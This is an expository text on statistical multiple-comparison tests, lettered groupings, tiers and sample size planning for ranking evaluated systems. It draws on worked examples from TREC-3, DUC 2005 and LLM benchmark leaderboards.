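The University of Queensland's *Multiple Comparisons* describes Fisher's least significant difference (LSD) as the margin of error for a single comparison. In the example the LSD is 3.09 points, which is small enough to separate S2 from S3. The LSD test holds the false positive rate at 5% for each pair, but it does not control the chance of at least one false positive across all pairs.

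Running the LSD only after a significant F test helps when all the systems are equally good, because the F test will then be non-significant 95% of the time. It fails when the table contains a bad system, as most leaderboards do. The bad system makes F significant almost every time, and the LSD then compares the others as if there had been no F test. With three equally good systems and one bad one, the chance of finding a false difference among the three is about 12%.

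The Newman–Keuls test starts with the widest gap and lowers the threshold as the gaps span fewer systems. In the example, it first compares S1 with S4 using the critical value for four means, which gives the same 4.22-point threshold as Tukey's test. The threshold is then 3.79 points for the gaps that span three systems, S1–S3 and S2–S4, and 3.09 points for neighbouring systems. S2's lead over S3 is again significant. If a wider gap had fallen short of its threshold, the test would have treated all the gaps inside it as non-significant without testing them.

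Abdi and Williams show the greater power of the Newman–Keuls test on invented data modelled on a classic experiment, in which people watched a film of a car accident and estimated the cars' speed. Ten people answered each of five wordings of the question, and the mean estimates ran from 30 for "contacted" to 46 for "smashed". Tukey's test found only that widest gap significant, while Newman–Keuls also found two gaps of 11 significant. Abdi and Williams note that no one can compute the exact chance of a false result with Newman–Keuls, and that it gives no confidence intervals.

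On a leaderboard, Newman–Keuls can have a high chance of reporting at least one false difference. If 42 systems form 21 pairs of equally good systems, and the pairs are far apart from one another, Newman–Keuls finds all the wide gaps significant and then tests each of the 21 tied pairs at 5%. The chance of at least one false difference is then 1 − 0.95^21, or 66%. Tukey's test would apply the threshold for 42 systems to each of those pairs.

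Duncan's test works inward in the same way, but its thresholds are still lower, so it makes almost no correction for multiple comparisons. According to NAG's *G01FMF*, the manual page for a routine that computes the studentized range, Duncan's test compares the highest and lowest of *r* means using a critical value at a confidence level of 0.95^(r−1) instead of 0.95. The accepted risk of a false result is then 14% for four equally good systems and 88% for 42. In the example, the thresholds are 3.09, 3.24 and 3.33 points for sets of two, three and four systems.

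### Bonferroni's correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For six pairs at an overall level of 5%, it tests each pair at 0.83%, which in the example requires a gap of 4.48 points. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whatever the comparisons are and however they depend on one another. Tukey's test is less strict because it accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a system.

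Bonferroni is the better choice when the evaluator has planned only a few comparisons. Suppose a company already uses S4 and wants to compare it with each of the three newcomers, ignoring differences among the newcomers. Three tests at 1.67% require a gap of 3.95 points, less than Tukey's 4.22. This lower threshold is valid only if the company chose the three comparisons before seeing the results.

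Ferro and Sanderson compared the corrections on 110 search runs from TREC's 2004 robust track. They drew 1,000 random samples of topics at each of several sizes and counted how many of the 5,995 pairs each method found significant, on average:

| Topics | t-test, no correction | Tukey's HSD | t-test with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,254 | 327 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 3,361 | 1,432 | 889 |
| 50 | 4,042 | 2,104 | 1,869 |
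| 125 | 4,721 | 3,134 | 3,159 |

The Bonferroni correction fails at five topics partly because each t-test estimates the noise from only one pair's five score differences. This leaves four degrees of freedom, so after correction for 5,995 tests a difference must be about 29 standard errors to be significant. Tukey's test pools the noise from all 110 runs, which gives it 436 degrees of freedom, and requires a difference of about 4.4 standard errors. With the pooled MSE, as in the example above, Bonferroni would be only a little stricter than Tukey.

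At 125 topics, the Bonferroni-corrected t-test found slightly more differing pairs than Tukey's HSD because it uses each pair's own noise. Two versions of one search engine tend to succeed and fail on the same topics, so their difference varies less than a noise estimate averaged over all 110 runs would suggest. Ferro and Sanderson attribute much of this effect to the thresholds, but Bonferroni's is stricter than Tukey's in their example of five runs and 25 topics. They give 0.62 for Bonferroni and 0.79 for Tukey and call Bonferroni more liberal, but the two figures are in different units. Bonferroni's is in standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which are on average √2 times as large as the √MSE used for Tukey's. In Tukey's units, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.87.

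Ferro and Sanderson's estimate that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results are false comes from the same table. It wrongly counts every pair that a correction removes as a false positive. If the two systems in each of the 5,995 pairs were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would flag only about 300 pairs on average, but Tukey's test removed 1,587 at 125 topics. Most of those must have been real differences, which Tukey's test missed because it is strict enough to give a 95% chance of having no false result anywhere in the list.

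### Scheffé's test on the TREC-3 runs

Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein grouped the TREC-3 runs with Scheffé's test, which has much less power than Tukey's HSD to detect differences between pairs of systems. It has less power because it controls the chance of a false positive across every possible contrast, meaning any comparison between weighted averages of systems, such as the average of all university runs against the average of all company runs. There are infinitely many contrasts, and the evaluator may pick any of them after seeing the data. If ten systems split into two tied halves, Scheffé's test could confirm that the top half is better on average than the bottom half, which no comparison of single pairs could do.

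The smallest significant gap between two systems under Scheffé's test is

√((m − 1) × F) × √(2 × MSE / n)

where *F* is the critical value of the F test. For a few systems this is only slightly wider than Tukey's. In the example it is 4.60 points against 4.22, and in NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons*, a handbook chapter that works through both methods on four groups, Scheffé's intervals are about 9% wider. NIST accordingly prefers Tukey's method when only pairs are of interest. The difference grows with the number of systems, because the √(m − 1) in Scheffé's formula increases much faster than *q*.

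Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein published a minimum difference of 0.158 in average precision, which put 20 of the 42 runs in the top group, the runs not significantly different from the leader. They did not run Tukey's test, but their ANOVA table supplies what it needs. The error sum of squares of 21.93 on 2,009 degrees of freedom gives an MSE of 0.0109, *q* for 42 systems is about 5.54, and with 50 queries

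HSD = 5.54 × √(0.0109 / 50) = 0.082

The seventh run trails the leader by 0.081 and the eighth by 0.085, so the top group shrinks from 20 runs to seven. The table below shows the same calculation for the other tests, all using the pooled MSE. Only Scheffé's critical difference of 0.158 and top group of 20 runs are Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein's own figures. The rest are new calculations from their published means and error.

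| Test | Smallest significant gap, four-system example | Smallest significant gap, TREC-3 | Runs in TREC-3's top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's LSD | 3.09 | 0.041 | 2 |
| Duncan | 3.09 to 3.33 | 0.041 to 0.053 | 2 |
| Newman–Keuls | 3.09 to 4.22 | 0.041 to 0.082 | 2 |
| Tukey's HSD | 4.22 | 0.082 | 7 |
| Bonferroni | 4.48 | 0.084 | 7 |
| Scheffé | 4.60 | 0.158 | 20 |

Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein were surprised at how many runs they could not tell apart, and attributed this to the variation between queries. Interaction between runs and queries widens the groups under any test. But thirteen of the 20 runs were in the top group only because Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein used Scheffé's test, whose extra protection they didn't need since they compared only pairs. Even with Tukey's test, the threshold of 0.082 is almost a fifth of the leader's score of 0.423, so fifty queries still leave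 a lot of uncertainty about the top runs.

### Unequal numbers of items

The HSD formula assumes that every system has the same number of scores. When the numbers differ, evaluators use the Tukey–Kramer form, which gives each pair its own threshold. For systems *i* and *j* with n_i and n_j items, the smallest significant gap is

(q / √2) × √(MSE × (1/n_i + 1/n_j))

When every system has the same number of items, the Tukey-Kramer adjustment reduces to the ordinary HSD. If two systems have 100 items each and a third has 25, the gap needed for significance is 58% wider for comparisons with the third system than for the comparison between the first two. The family-wise error rate stays at or slightly below 5%.

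The Tukey–Kramer formula suits systems that ran on separate sets of items. When systems share items but some scores are missing, the uncertainty depends on more than the counts, because an incomplete system's mean relies on the two-way model's estimates of the missing scores. If S4 had no scores on D2 and D4, the bracket for S1 and S4 would be 1/5 + 1/3, or 0.533, but the two-way model gives 0.578, so the Tukey–Kramer threshold would be about 4% too low. Software that fits the two-way model reports the right standard error for each pair, and the evaluator multiplies it by q/√2 to get the threshold.

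## Turning pairwise results into lettered groups and reading them

A letter display condenses the results of all the pairwise tests into one column beside the scores. Two systems that share at least one letter do not differ significantly, and two systems with no letter in common do. For the example it looks like this:

| System | Mean | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 73 | A |
| S2 | 71 | AB |
| S3 | 67 | B |
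| S4 | 60 | C |

A reader can recover all six pairwise results from the last column. S1 and S2 share A, S2 and S3 share B, and no other pair shares a letter, so the other four pairs differ significantly.

### Building the display with one threshold

When every system has a score on every item, the HSD applies to all pairs, and an evaluator can work out the letters by hand:

1. Sort the systems from the highest mean to the lowest.
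2. From each system in turn, go down the list for as long as the gap to the starting system is no larger than the HSD. The systems covered form a run.
3. Drop every run that lies entirely within another run.
4. Give each remaining run a letter, beginning with A at the top.

Only the two ends of a run need checking, because all the gaps inside it are smaller. In the example, the HSD is 4.22 points. The run from S1 stops at S2 because S3 is 6 points behind S1. The run from S2 reaches S3, which is 4 points behind S2. The run from S3 contains only S3, which is already in the run from S2, so it gets no letter. S4 is a run by itself and gets C.

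The letter A does not always mark the best group. In *Simple Visualizations of Paired Comparisons*, Graves and Piepho show a cholesterol study in which the most effective of five treatments is labeled d, because the lettering starts from the smallest effect.

### Building the display from any set of pairwise results

The method of runs fails when the threshold differs from pair to pair, as it does when some scores are missing or when each pair has its own noise estimate. *Re-engineering CLDs*, a guide that accompanies the R package emmeans, gives a simulated example with seven treatments and between 2 and 29 observations on each. Treatment A has a mean of 16.4 and differs significantly from treatment G, at 15.3. Treatment F, at 16.6, is further from G but does not differ significantly from it, because F has only two observations. G and F therefore need a shared letter that A does not have,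 but an unbroken run from G to F would include A. A system with scores on only a few items could cause the same problem on a leaderboard.

For a long time, statistical software printed letters only for balanced data. For other data, it gave researchers long lists of p-values. According to *Buchstabendarstellung für alle paarweisen multiplen Vergleiche* (2002), a conference abstract on extending letters to such data, these lists often led researchers to skip multiple comparisons.

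A letter display exists for any set of results. As Gramm, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Compact Letter Displays*, point out, one could simply give each non-significant pair its own letter, though this would take far too many letters. Piepho (2004), in *An Algorithm for a Letter-Based Representation of All-Pairwise Comparisons*, offered a more economical method, known as insert-and-absorb. The code in *R/cld.R*, part of the R package multcomp, implements it as follows. It starts with one column that contains every system, as if nothing differed. For each significant pair, it looks for columns that contain both systems and replaces each of them with two copies, one without the first system of the pair and one without the second. It then deletes any column whose members all appear together in another column. In the example, the four significant pairs change the columns like this:

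| Significant pair | Columns after splitting | Columns after deleting |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | {S1, S2, S3, S4} | {S1, S2, S3, S4} |
| S1–S3 | {S2, S3, S4}, {S1, S2, S4} | {S2, S3, S4}, {S1, S2, S4} |
| S1–S4 | {S2, S3, S4}, {S2, S4}, {S1, S2} | {S2, S3, S4}, {S1, S2} |
| S2–S4 | {S3, S4}, {S2, S3}, {S1, S2} | {S3, S4}, {S2, S3}, {S1, S2} |
| S3–S4 | {S4}, {S3}, {S2, S3}, {S1, S2} | {S4}, {S2, S3}, {S1, S2} |

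The three remaining columns are the groups C, B and A that the evaluator found by hand. The two methods always agree when a single threshold applies.

Finally, the code removes redundant letters. Suppose five products carry the letters A, AB, ABC, BC and C. The middle product shares A with the second product and C with the fourth, so it can lose its B without changing the result for any pair. aigorahub's *cld-reducer*, which searches for the smallest possible number of letters, reduces 56 letters to 44 in a wheat trial with 20 varieties. Two programs can therefore print different letters for the same results, and a system with three letters does not necessarily share a letter with more systems than one with two letters does.

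Large tables can need many letters. In crop trials that Gramm and colleagues analysed, 17 varieties of triticale needed 5 letters, but 124 varieties of wheat needed at least 49, and insert-and-absorb used 56. In the worst case, n systems need n²/4 letters. If every pair is compared against the same threshold, n systems never need more than n letters, because each letter covers a run of consecutive systems in the ranking and each run starts at a different system.

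### Why shared letters do not mean equal systems

Two systems that share a letter are no more than 4.22 points apart. If sharing a letter meant being equally good, S1 and S3 would be equally good, because each shares a letter with S2. But S1 and S3 differ significantly, because they can both be within 4.22 points of S2 and still be more than 4.22 points from each other.

If S1 and S3 have different true means, S2's true mean cannot equal both. At least one of the two non-significant results is therefore a false negative, and the data do not show which. The letters AB mean that the evaluator cannot tell whether S2 belongs with S1, with S3 or with neither. They don't mean that S2 is halfway between them in quality.

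Systems that share a letter are not necessarily equal. At DUC 2005, ten people and 32 programs summarised news articles, and *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang, 2005) reports lettered groups based on an ANOVA of their ROUGE-2 scores. One person, H, scored 0.0897 and did not differ significantly from either another person, F, at 0.0947, or the best program, at 0.0725. But F was significantly better than that program, so the two non-significant results cannot both mean equality. Dang suggests that the test may have been too conservative to separate H from the program. On ROUGE-SU4, a related measure that also counts pairs of words with other words between them, every person was significantly better than every program.

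The true means in the emmeans example are known, so we can see the errors in its grouping. G and F share a symbol even though their true means are 16 and 17. The display also separates A from G, which both have a true mean of 16. This is a false positive, which Tukey's method allows in up to 5% of experiments.

The number of letters isn't the number of quality levels. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein needed 13 letters, A to M, for the TREC-3 runs, but with their threshold of 0.158, at most three runs can all differ significantly from one another. One such set is the leader at 0.423, the run in 21st place at 0.258 and a run near the bottom at 0.082. The other letters arise because the remaining runs fill the space between these three. Similarly, with a threshold of 4.22 points, two systems 9 points apart get two letters. If eight more systems enter at one-point intervals between them, the display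 needs six letters, but still no three systems all differ significantly from one another.

### Reading the DUC 2005 tables

The programs at DUC 2005 had to answer a question on each of 50 topics in at most 250 words, drawing on 25 to 50 newspaper articles. Assessors graded each summary's responsiveness, meaning how much of its information helped answer the question, and five aspects of its readability. For each measure, NIST ranked the 32 programs on every topic, as the Friedman test does, and applied Tukey's criterion to the average ranks. Dang published the resulting letters. The table below summarises four of the six measures, and its last two columns are new counts from those letters.

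| Measure | Programs with an A | Letters used | Significantly different pairs (of 496) | Most programs that all differ from one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 24 | 8 | 110 | 3 |
| Non-redundancy | 29 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Referential clarity | 2 | 9 | 122 | 3 |
| Responsiveness | 24 | 7 | 77 | 3 |

On grammaticality, system 16 came first with only the letter A, and system 10 came last with only the letter H. They share no letter, so system 16 is significantly better. Systems 13 and 7, in 24th and 25th place, fall on either side of the A group's boundary. System 13 has the letters A to F and system 7 has B to G, so they share five letters and the test found no significant difference between them. Only three programs, the ones with no letter but A, are significantly better than system 7. A reader who looked only at which systems have an A would wrongly conclude that system 13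 is significantly better than system 7.

The 24 programs with an A also differ in how many others they significantly outperform. Systems 16, 14 and 5 are significantly better than eight programs, while system 13 is better than only three. Readers can see this from the other letters, since a program with only an A differs significantly from every program outside the A group.

Still, the boundary of the A group had some meaning. NIST also compared the programs with the ten people, using a different test because the people had not covered every topic. The eight programs without an A on grammaticality were the same eight that scored significantly worse than the least grammatical person.

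On responsiveness, no two of the 24 programs with an A differ significantly, so the table cannot support a claim that one of them beats another. It does support the claim that the leader, system 10, is better than each of the eight programs without an A. System 10 had come last on grammaticality. The baseline, a simple program that returned the first 250 words of the most recent article, shows the opposite pattern, and was significantly worse than eight programs on responsiveness and better than only one.

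Referential clarity measures whether a reader can tell whom or what each pronoun and name refers to. The baseline was the only program with just the letter A, so it was significantly better than every other program except system 12, which had the letters AB. System 12 took its sentences, in their original order, from one article per topic, so like the baseline it largely avoided mixing text from different articles. System 12 was not significantly different from the baseline or from the six other programs with a B, even though the baseline was significantly better than those six.

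The size of the top group is a poor guide to how well a test distinguishes systems, as the results for grammaticality and referential clarity also show. The A group has 24 members on one measure and two on the other, yet the numbers of separated pairs are similar, at 110 and 122. On referential clarity, 54 of the 122 pairs involve the baseline or system 12. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein used the size of the top group to compare measures at TREC-3. They judged average precision, with 20 runs in that group, more discriminating than precision over the first 100 documents, with 31. They needed to count the separated pairs to support that judgement.

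### Tiers

Many readers want each system to be in exactly one group, called a tier. The simplest way to form tiers is to compare each system with the best one in its tier.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used this rule to rank systems in a contest on predicting how people disagree when they label text. The best system starts the first tier. Each system down the list joins that tier if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems on the same items, finds no significant difference from the tier's best system at the 5% level. The first system that differs significantly starts a new tier, and the systems below it are compared with it instead.

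With Tukey's threshold, this rule sorts the example into {S1, S2}, {S3} and {S4}. S3 starts a new tier because it is 6 points behind S1, and S4 starts another because it is 7 points behind S3. The rule never compares S2 with S3, so the boundary between them suggests a difference that the test did not find.

The boundary also depends on which system leads. Without S1, the ANOVA on the other three systems gives an HSD of 4.69 points. S2 now leads and S3 is 4 points behind, so the tiers are {S2, S3} and {S4}. S2 and S3 were in different tiers before, although neither score has changed.

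On the contest's sarcasm ratings, where a lower score is better, Opt-ICL scored 0.746 and DeMeVa 0.792, and both ranked first. McMaster scored 0.803 and ranked third. The two top-ranked systems differ by 0.046, while DeMeVa and McMaster differ by only 0.011. A direct test might still have separated DeMeVa from McMaster, since a small but consistent difference can be significant, but the rule did not require one. The organisers then averaged each team's ranks over four datasets, so where the boundaries between ranks fell affected the overall standings.

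On the TREC-3 runs, with the published threshold of 0.158, the rule would produce three tiers. The 20th-place run, at 0.269, would be in the first tier, and the 21st, at 0.258, would lead the second. With a single threshold, the number of tiers always equals the largest number of runs that all differ significantly from one another. The number of tiers is therefore a better indication than the number of letters of how many levels the data can distinguish, even though the boundaries between tiers are partly arbitrary.

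Scott and Knott (1974), in *A Cluster Analysis Method for Grouping Means in the Analysis of Variance*, form tiers from the top down instead, by splitting the whole list. The method sorts the *k* means and considers every place to cut the list in two. It chooses the cut with the largest sum of squares between the two parts, called *B*, and tests whether the cut is justified with

λ = π / (2(π − 2)) × B / σ²

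Here σ² estimates the variance of a single mean, assuming all *k* systems are equally good. It equals the sum of the squared deviations of the means from their average, plus ν × MSE/n, all divided by k + ν, where ν is the error degrees of freedom. If λ exceeds the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with k/(π − 2) degrees of freedom, the method splits the list and repeats the procedure on each part.

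In the example, cutting after S1, S2 or S3 gives a *B* of 36.75, 72.25 or 80.08. The last is the largest, and its λ of 15.9 exceeds the critical value of 8.7, so S4 splits off. Among the other three, the best cut is between S2 and S3, where λ is 11.2 and the critical value is 7.2, so S3 splits off as well. For S1 and S2, λ is 2.7, below the critical value of 5.5, so they stay together. The tiers are again {S1, S2}, {S3} and {S4}.

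The second split shows that S1, S2 and S3 are unlikely to be equally good and that the best single cut falls before S3. S1's six-point lead over S3 contributes to this result, so the split is not a test of S2 against S3. With ten evenly spaced systems, a significant first split would put the fifth and sixth in different tiers, even though they would be no further apart than the fourth and fifth.

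Like the Newman–Keuls test, Scott–Knott is likely to report at least one false difference when a table contains many well-separated pairs of equally good systems, because it effectively tests each pair at about the 5% level. It is popular partly because it is convenient to run. Faria, Jelihovschi and Allaman (2026) maintain an R package that accepts the output of an ordinary ANOVA and handles unequal numbers of scores.

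### What each presentation leaves out

Tiers leave out the overlaps between lettered groups. This does no harm where no letter is shared across the boundary between tiers, as between S3 and S4 or between people and programs on ROUGE-SU4. Anywhere else, tiers split some pairs of systems that the test could not distinguish.

Letters show whether each pair differs significantly, but not how close the result was to the threshold. S2's near-significant lead over S3 looks the same as S1's much smaller lead over S2, because both pairs share a letter. Letters also draw attention to the wrong results, since a shared letter looks like a finding but marks a pair for which the test found no significant difference. This is the main objection in the emmeans guide. One of the guide's remedies is to reverse the code, so that systems share a letter only if they differ significantly. The example would then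 read S1 A, S2 B, S3 A and S4 AB. The information is the same, but the groups no longer consist of neighbours in the ranking. The other remedy gives systems a common letter only if a separate equivalence test has shown them to be close.

Listing the significant pairs avoids the letter code but takes more space. Nenkova (2005), in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*, compared people and programs from earlier DUC evaluations and had 507 comparisons for a single task. The paper had no room for all the confidence intervals, so Nenkova listed the summarisers that each one significantly outperformed. That table shows which differences were significant but not their size or the precision of the estimates. Burda's *paircompviz* draws the significant differences as arrows between systems, which are easy to follow but require a diagram instead of a column of text.

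When the same HSD applies to every pair, an evaluator can restore most of the information the letters leave out by printing the means and the HSD beside them. In the four-system table, a reader can calculate the simultaneous confidence interval for any pair from the means and the HSD of 4.22 points.

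## How many documents the groups need

If the evaluator had stopped after the first two documents, S1 and S2 would have tied at 73 points, with S3 at 67.5 and S4 at 60. The HSD would have been 9.4 points instead of 4.2, and the group letters for S1 to S4 would have been A, A, AB and B. S3 would not have differed significantly from S4, even though it beat S4 by 5 points on one document and 10 on the other.

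The number of items, *n*, affects the HSD in two ways. First, the standard error is √(MSE/n), so going from five documents to two makes it 58% larger for the same MSE. Second, the error degrees of freedom, (m − 1)(n − 1), fall from 12 to 3. With only three degrees of freedom the MSE is a very rough estimate, so the critical value *q* rises from 4.20 to 6.82. The first two documents have a lower MSE than all five (3.79 against 5.04), so the table below uses an MSE of 5.04 throughout to show the effect of the number of documents alone.

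| Documents | Error degrees of freedom | q | HSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6.82 | 10.84 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.90 | 6.35 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.20 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 27 | 3.87 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 57 | 3.74 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 147 | 3.67 | 1.17 |

Beyond about ten documents *q* hardly changes, and halving the HSD takes four times as many documents.

The next table applies the same formula to the 42 runs of TREC-3, whose MSE was 0.0109. The last column shows how many runs would be within one HSD of the leader if every run kept its published mean.

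| Queries | HSD (average precision) | Runs in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 26 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 2 |

### Recognising a test set that is too small

With five queries, 36 of the 42 runs would share the letter A, including one that scored 0.169 against the leader's 0.423. When nearly every system shares one letter, the test set was usually too small, but the systems may also be close together. TREC-3 had a second task, routing, with 34 runs and 50 queries. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein's published analysis of variance for routing gives an HSD of 0.071, lower than the main task's 0.082. Yet 13 routing runs fall within one HSD of the leader, compared with seven in the main task, because the best routing runs had similar scores.

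The HSD is therefore a better guide than the size of the top group. The evaluator should compare it with the smallest gap that would change a decision. If a company would switch summarisers for a gain of three points, an HSD of 9.4 is too large to help it choose, whatever letters the systems get. If the HSD were one point, a shared letter would be useful, because the company could rule out a three-point difference.

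*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of correct programs that 13 language models wrote in seven languages. One test used 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, and the other used ten heavier computing tasks. The 99 problems separated 42 of the 78 pairs of models and the ten tasks only 21, although the differences in speed were larger on the ten tasks. The slowest model's code took 3.6 times as long as the leader's on those tasks, compared with 1.6 times on LeetCode.

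On the ten tasks, eight models tied for the lead in speed. One of them, gpt-5.4-mini, had an estimated 31% chance of beating another model on a program that both had solved, compared with 72% for the leader. The model claude-sonnet-5-5 had a higher chance, at 44%, but was significantly worse than the leader. It had produced 68 correct programs out of 70, while gpt-5.4-mini had produced only 24, too few for the test to detect a significant difference from the leader. If failures count as missing scores, a system can therefore get into the top group by failing often.

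Rua and colleagues also found that no pair of models differed significantly in memory use on the 99 LeetCode problems, and every model's chance of winning was between 49% and 51%. This tie is informative because the same problems separated more than half the pairs on speed, so the test set was large enough to find differences. Rua and colleagues suggest that the language's own runtime may take up most of the memory, which would leave little for the models to influence.

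### What extra systems cost

Adding systems to a table raises the critical value *q*, which widens the gap two systems need to differ significantly. *Improving the Accuracy of System Performance Estimation by Using Shards* (Ferro and Sanderson, 2019) gives critical values for 500 degrees of freedom: 3.86 for 5 systems, 5.17 for 25 and 5.91 for 75. The required gap is therefore 53% wider with 75 systems than with 5. Because the HSD is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, keeping the gap the same as for 5 systems takes 2.3 times as many items.

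Very small test sets are an exception. With two documents, four systems leave three error degrees of freedom, and *q* is 6.82. Ten systems leave nine, and *q* falls to 5.74, because the better estimate of the noise outweighs the larger number of comparisons. Adding systems helps only if they are about as noisy as the others.

An evaluator who cares about only a few systems can lower the HSD by leaving the rest out of the table. With seven runs instead of 42 and the same MSE, the HSD for TREC-3 would have been 0.062 instead of 0.082. The lower threshold is valid only if the evaluator chooses the seven runs before seeing the scores.

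### Why 500 sentences are not always 500 items

Suppose an evaluator scores each system on 500 sentences, 50 from each of ten documents. If one document is about chemistry and S2 handles chemical names badly, S2 will lose points on many of that document's sentences. Those losses are largely the same piece of evidence repeated, but an ANOVA with 500 rows treats the document's 50 scores as independent.

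The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is here the number of sentences per document, not the number of systems. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar the score differences between two systems are for sentences from the same document. A document that is equally hard for both systems does not raise ρ, because its difficulty cancels in the differences. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would carry as much information. With 50 sentences per document and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 500 sentences count as about 46. An evaluator who ignored this would use a threshold 3.3 times too small.

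More sentences from the same documents hardly help. Five thousand sentences from the ten documents would count as 50, and no number of sentences can take the total above 10/ρ, which is 50 here. Spreading the original 500 sentences over more documents helps a great deal:

| Documents | Sentences per document | Equivalent independent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 46 |
| 50 | 10 | 179 |
| 250 | 2 | 417 |

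An evaluator who already has the scores can average them within each document without knowing ρ, as with the questions about one passage in DROP. The design effect is more useful for planning, when the evaluator must decide whether to collect more documents or more sentences.

Clustering also matters for Rua and colleagues' ten computing tasks, because each task appears in seven languages and gives up to seven programs per model. Their test separated 21 pairs of models when they resampled whole tasks, and 33 when they resampled individual programs as if they were independent. They kept the lower figure because a model's programs for the same task are correlated across languages.

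Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the score differences had an intraclass correlation of 0.036 within subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, this gives a design effect of 31.5 and raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

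That correction is unnecessary for comparing models on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, because the subjects are then not a sample of anything. It is needed to judge which model would do better on a fifteenth subject, though that judgment rests on only 14 clusters. Kotawala also grouped the questions into four levels of difficulty, after which none of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten models met the standard. That result is harder to interpret, because Kotawala sorted the questions by how well the same ten models had answered them.

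### Choosing the number of items in advance

The HSD is the smallest observed gap that counts as significant. The true gap has to be larger for the test to find it reliably. If the true gap is exactly one HSD, the observed gap falls below it about half the time, so the test misses the difference half the time. For 80% power, the minimum detectable difference is

HSD + 0.84 × √(2 × MSE / n)

where the second term is 0.84 standard errors of the difference between two means. For TREC-3 this is 0.082 + 0.018, or about 0.10 in average precision. Solving for *n* gives the number of items needed to detect a true gap *d*:

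n = 2 × MSE × (q/√2 + 0.84)² / d²

Since *q* depends slightly on *n*, the evaluator guesses *n*, looks up *q* and repeats the calculation until the answer settles.

In the four-system example, S1 leads S2 by two points. With 18 documents, an observed two-point gap would be significant, and about 30 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The estimate of 30 is uncertain because it relies on an MSE with only 12 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval for the error variance runs from 2.6 to 13.7, which corresponds to about 16 to 80 documents. A five-document pilot can show that five documents are too few, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many are needed.

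The 80% also applies to a single pair. Otero and colleagues' simulations showed that the chance of detecting every real difference in the table is much lower.

In information retrieval, this kind of planning is called topic set size design. *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (Sakai, 2016) reports that a paired t-test needs about 300 topics to detect a difference of 0.05 in mean average precision at 80% power. Less stable measures need more than 700. TREC test collections typically have 50. With the average noise from TREC-3, the formula for a single planned pair gives only about 70 topics for the same difference, and the formula for all pairs of 42 runs gives about 200. Sakai's 300 implies that the difference between two systems varies from topic to topic about twice as much as it did on average at TREC-3. Because the required number of topics depends heavily on the noise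 estimate, an evaluator should base that estimate on data from similar systems on similar items.

Such data are often hard to find. Sakai reviewed 1,055 papers published between 2006 and 2015 at SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference, and in the journal TOIS. At least 862 contained comparisons that called for a significance test, but only 133 reported enough detail for a power analysis. Sakai also warns that a negligible difference can be statistically significant in studies that average over thousands or millions of logged queries, so the minimum detectable difference can be too small as well as too large.

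Kotawala's formula for a single pair of systems uses the variation of their own score differences instead of a pooled MSE:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. For answers that are simply right or wrong, s² is the share of questions that exactly one of the two systems gets right, minus d². For two models that score 65% and 60% and whose answers have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1,028 questions. Kotawala tested the formula on three real pairs by drawing samples of the recommended size from their scores, and a paired test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

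Kotawala then applied it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing five models on four benchmarks, which makes 40 pairs. For 11 of them, the benchmark had fewer questions than the formula required to detect a gap as large as the one the leaderboard showed. Kotawala calls such pairs unresolved.

| Gap on the leaderboard | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
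| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

After a Bonferroni correction for the 40 comparisons, each pair needs up to 2.11 times as many questions, and 14 pairs are unresolved.

A gap can be statistically significant and still count as unresolved. Two models on the HellaSwag benchmark were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions, and the usual paired test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under 0.05. Yet the benchmark has only about half the questions the formula requires. When the observed gap goes into the formula, "resolved" means a p-value below about 0.005. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio between the actual and required number of questions carries no more information than the p-value does. The formula is most useful before the evaluation, with a gap the evaluator has chosen because it would matter.

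*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applied this kind of calculation to its own design, which tested ways to make language-model agents more reliable on 60 tasks per benchmark. For a paired test on pass-or-fail results to reach significance, at least six of the 60 tasks (ten percentage points) must change from fail to pass, with none changing the other way, because five give a p-value of 6.25%. A method with a true fix rate of 5% would have had a 7.9% chance of reaching significance, and an 80% chance would have required 157 tasks. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the method never breaks a task the agent used to complete.

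Evaluators with a large dataset can also measure the effect of sample size directly by drawing smaller samples from it. Lin, in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004), did this for the summaries of DUC 2001. The 95% confidence interval of one system's ROUGE-1 score, which measures the words shared with a human summary, was 0.234 wide with six documents and 0.048 wide with 136. The interval shrank by a factor of 4.9, close to the 4.8 that the square-root rule predicts.

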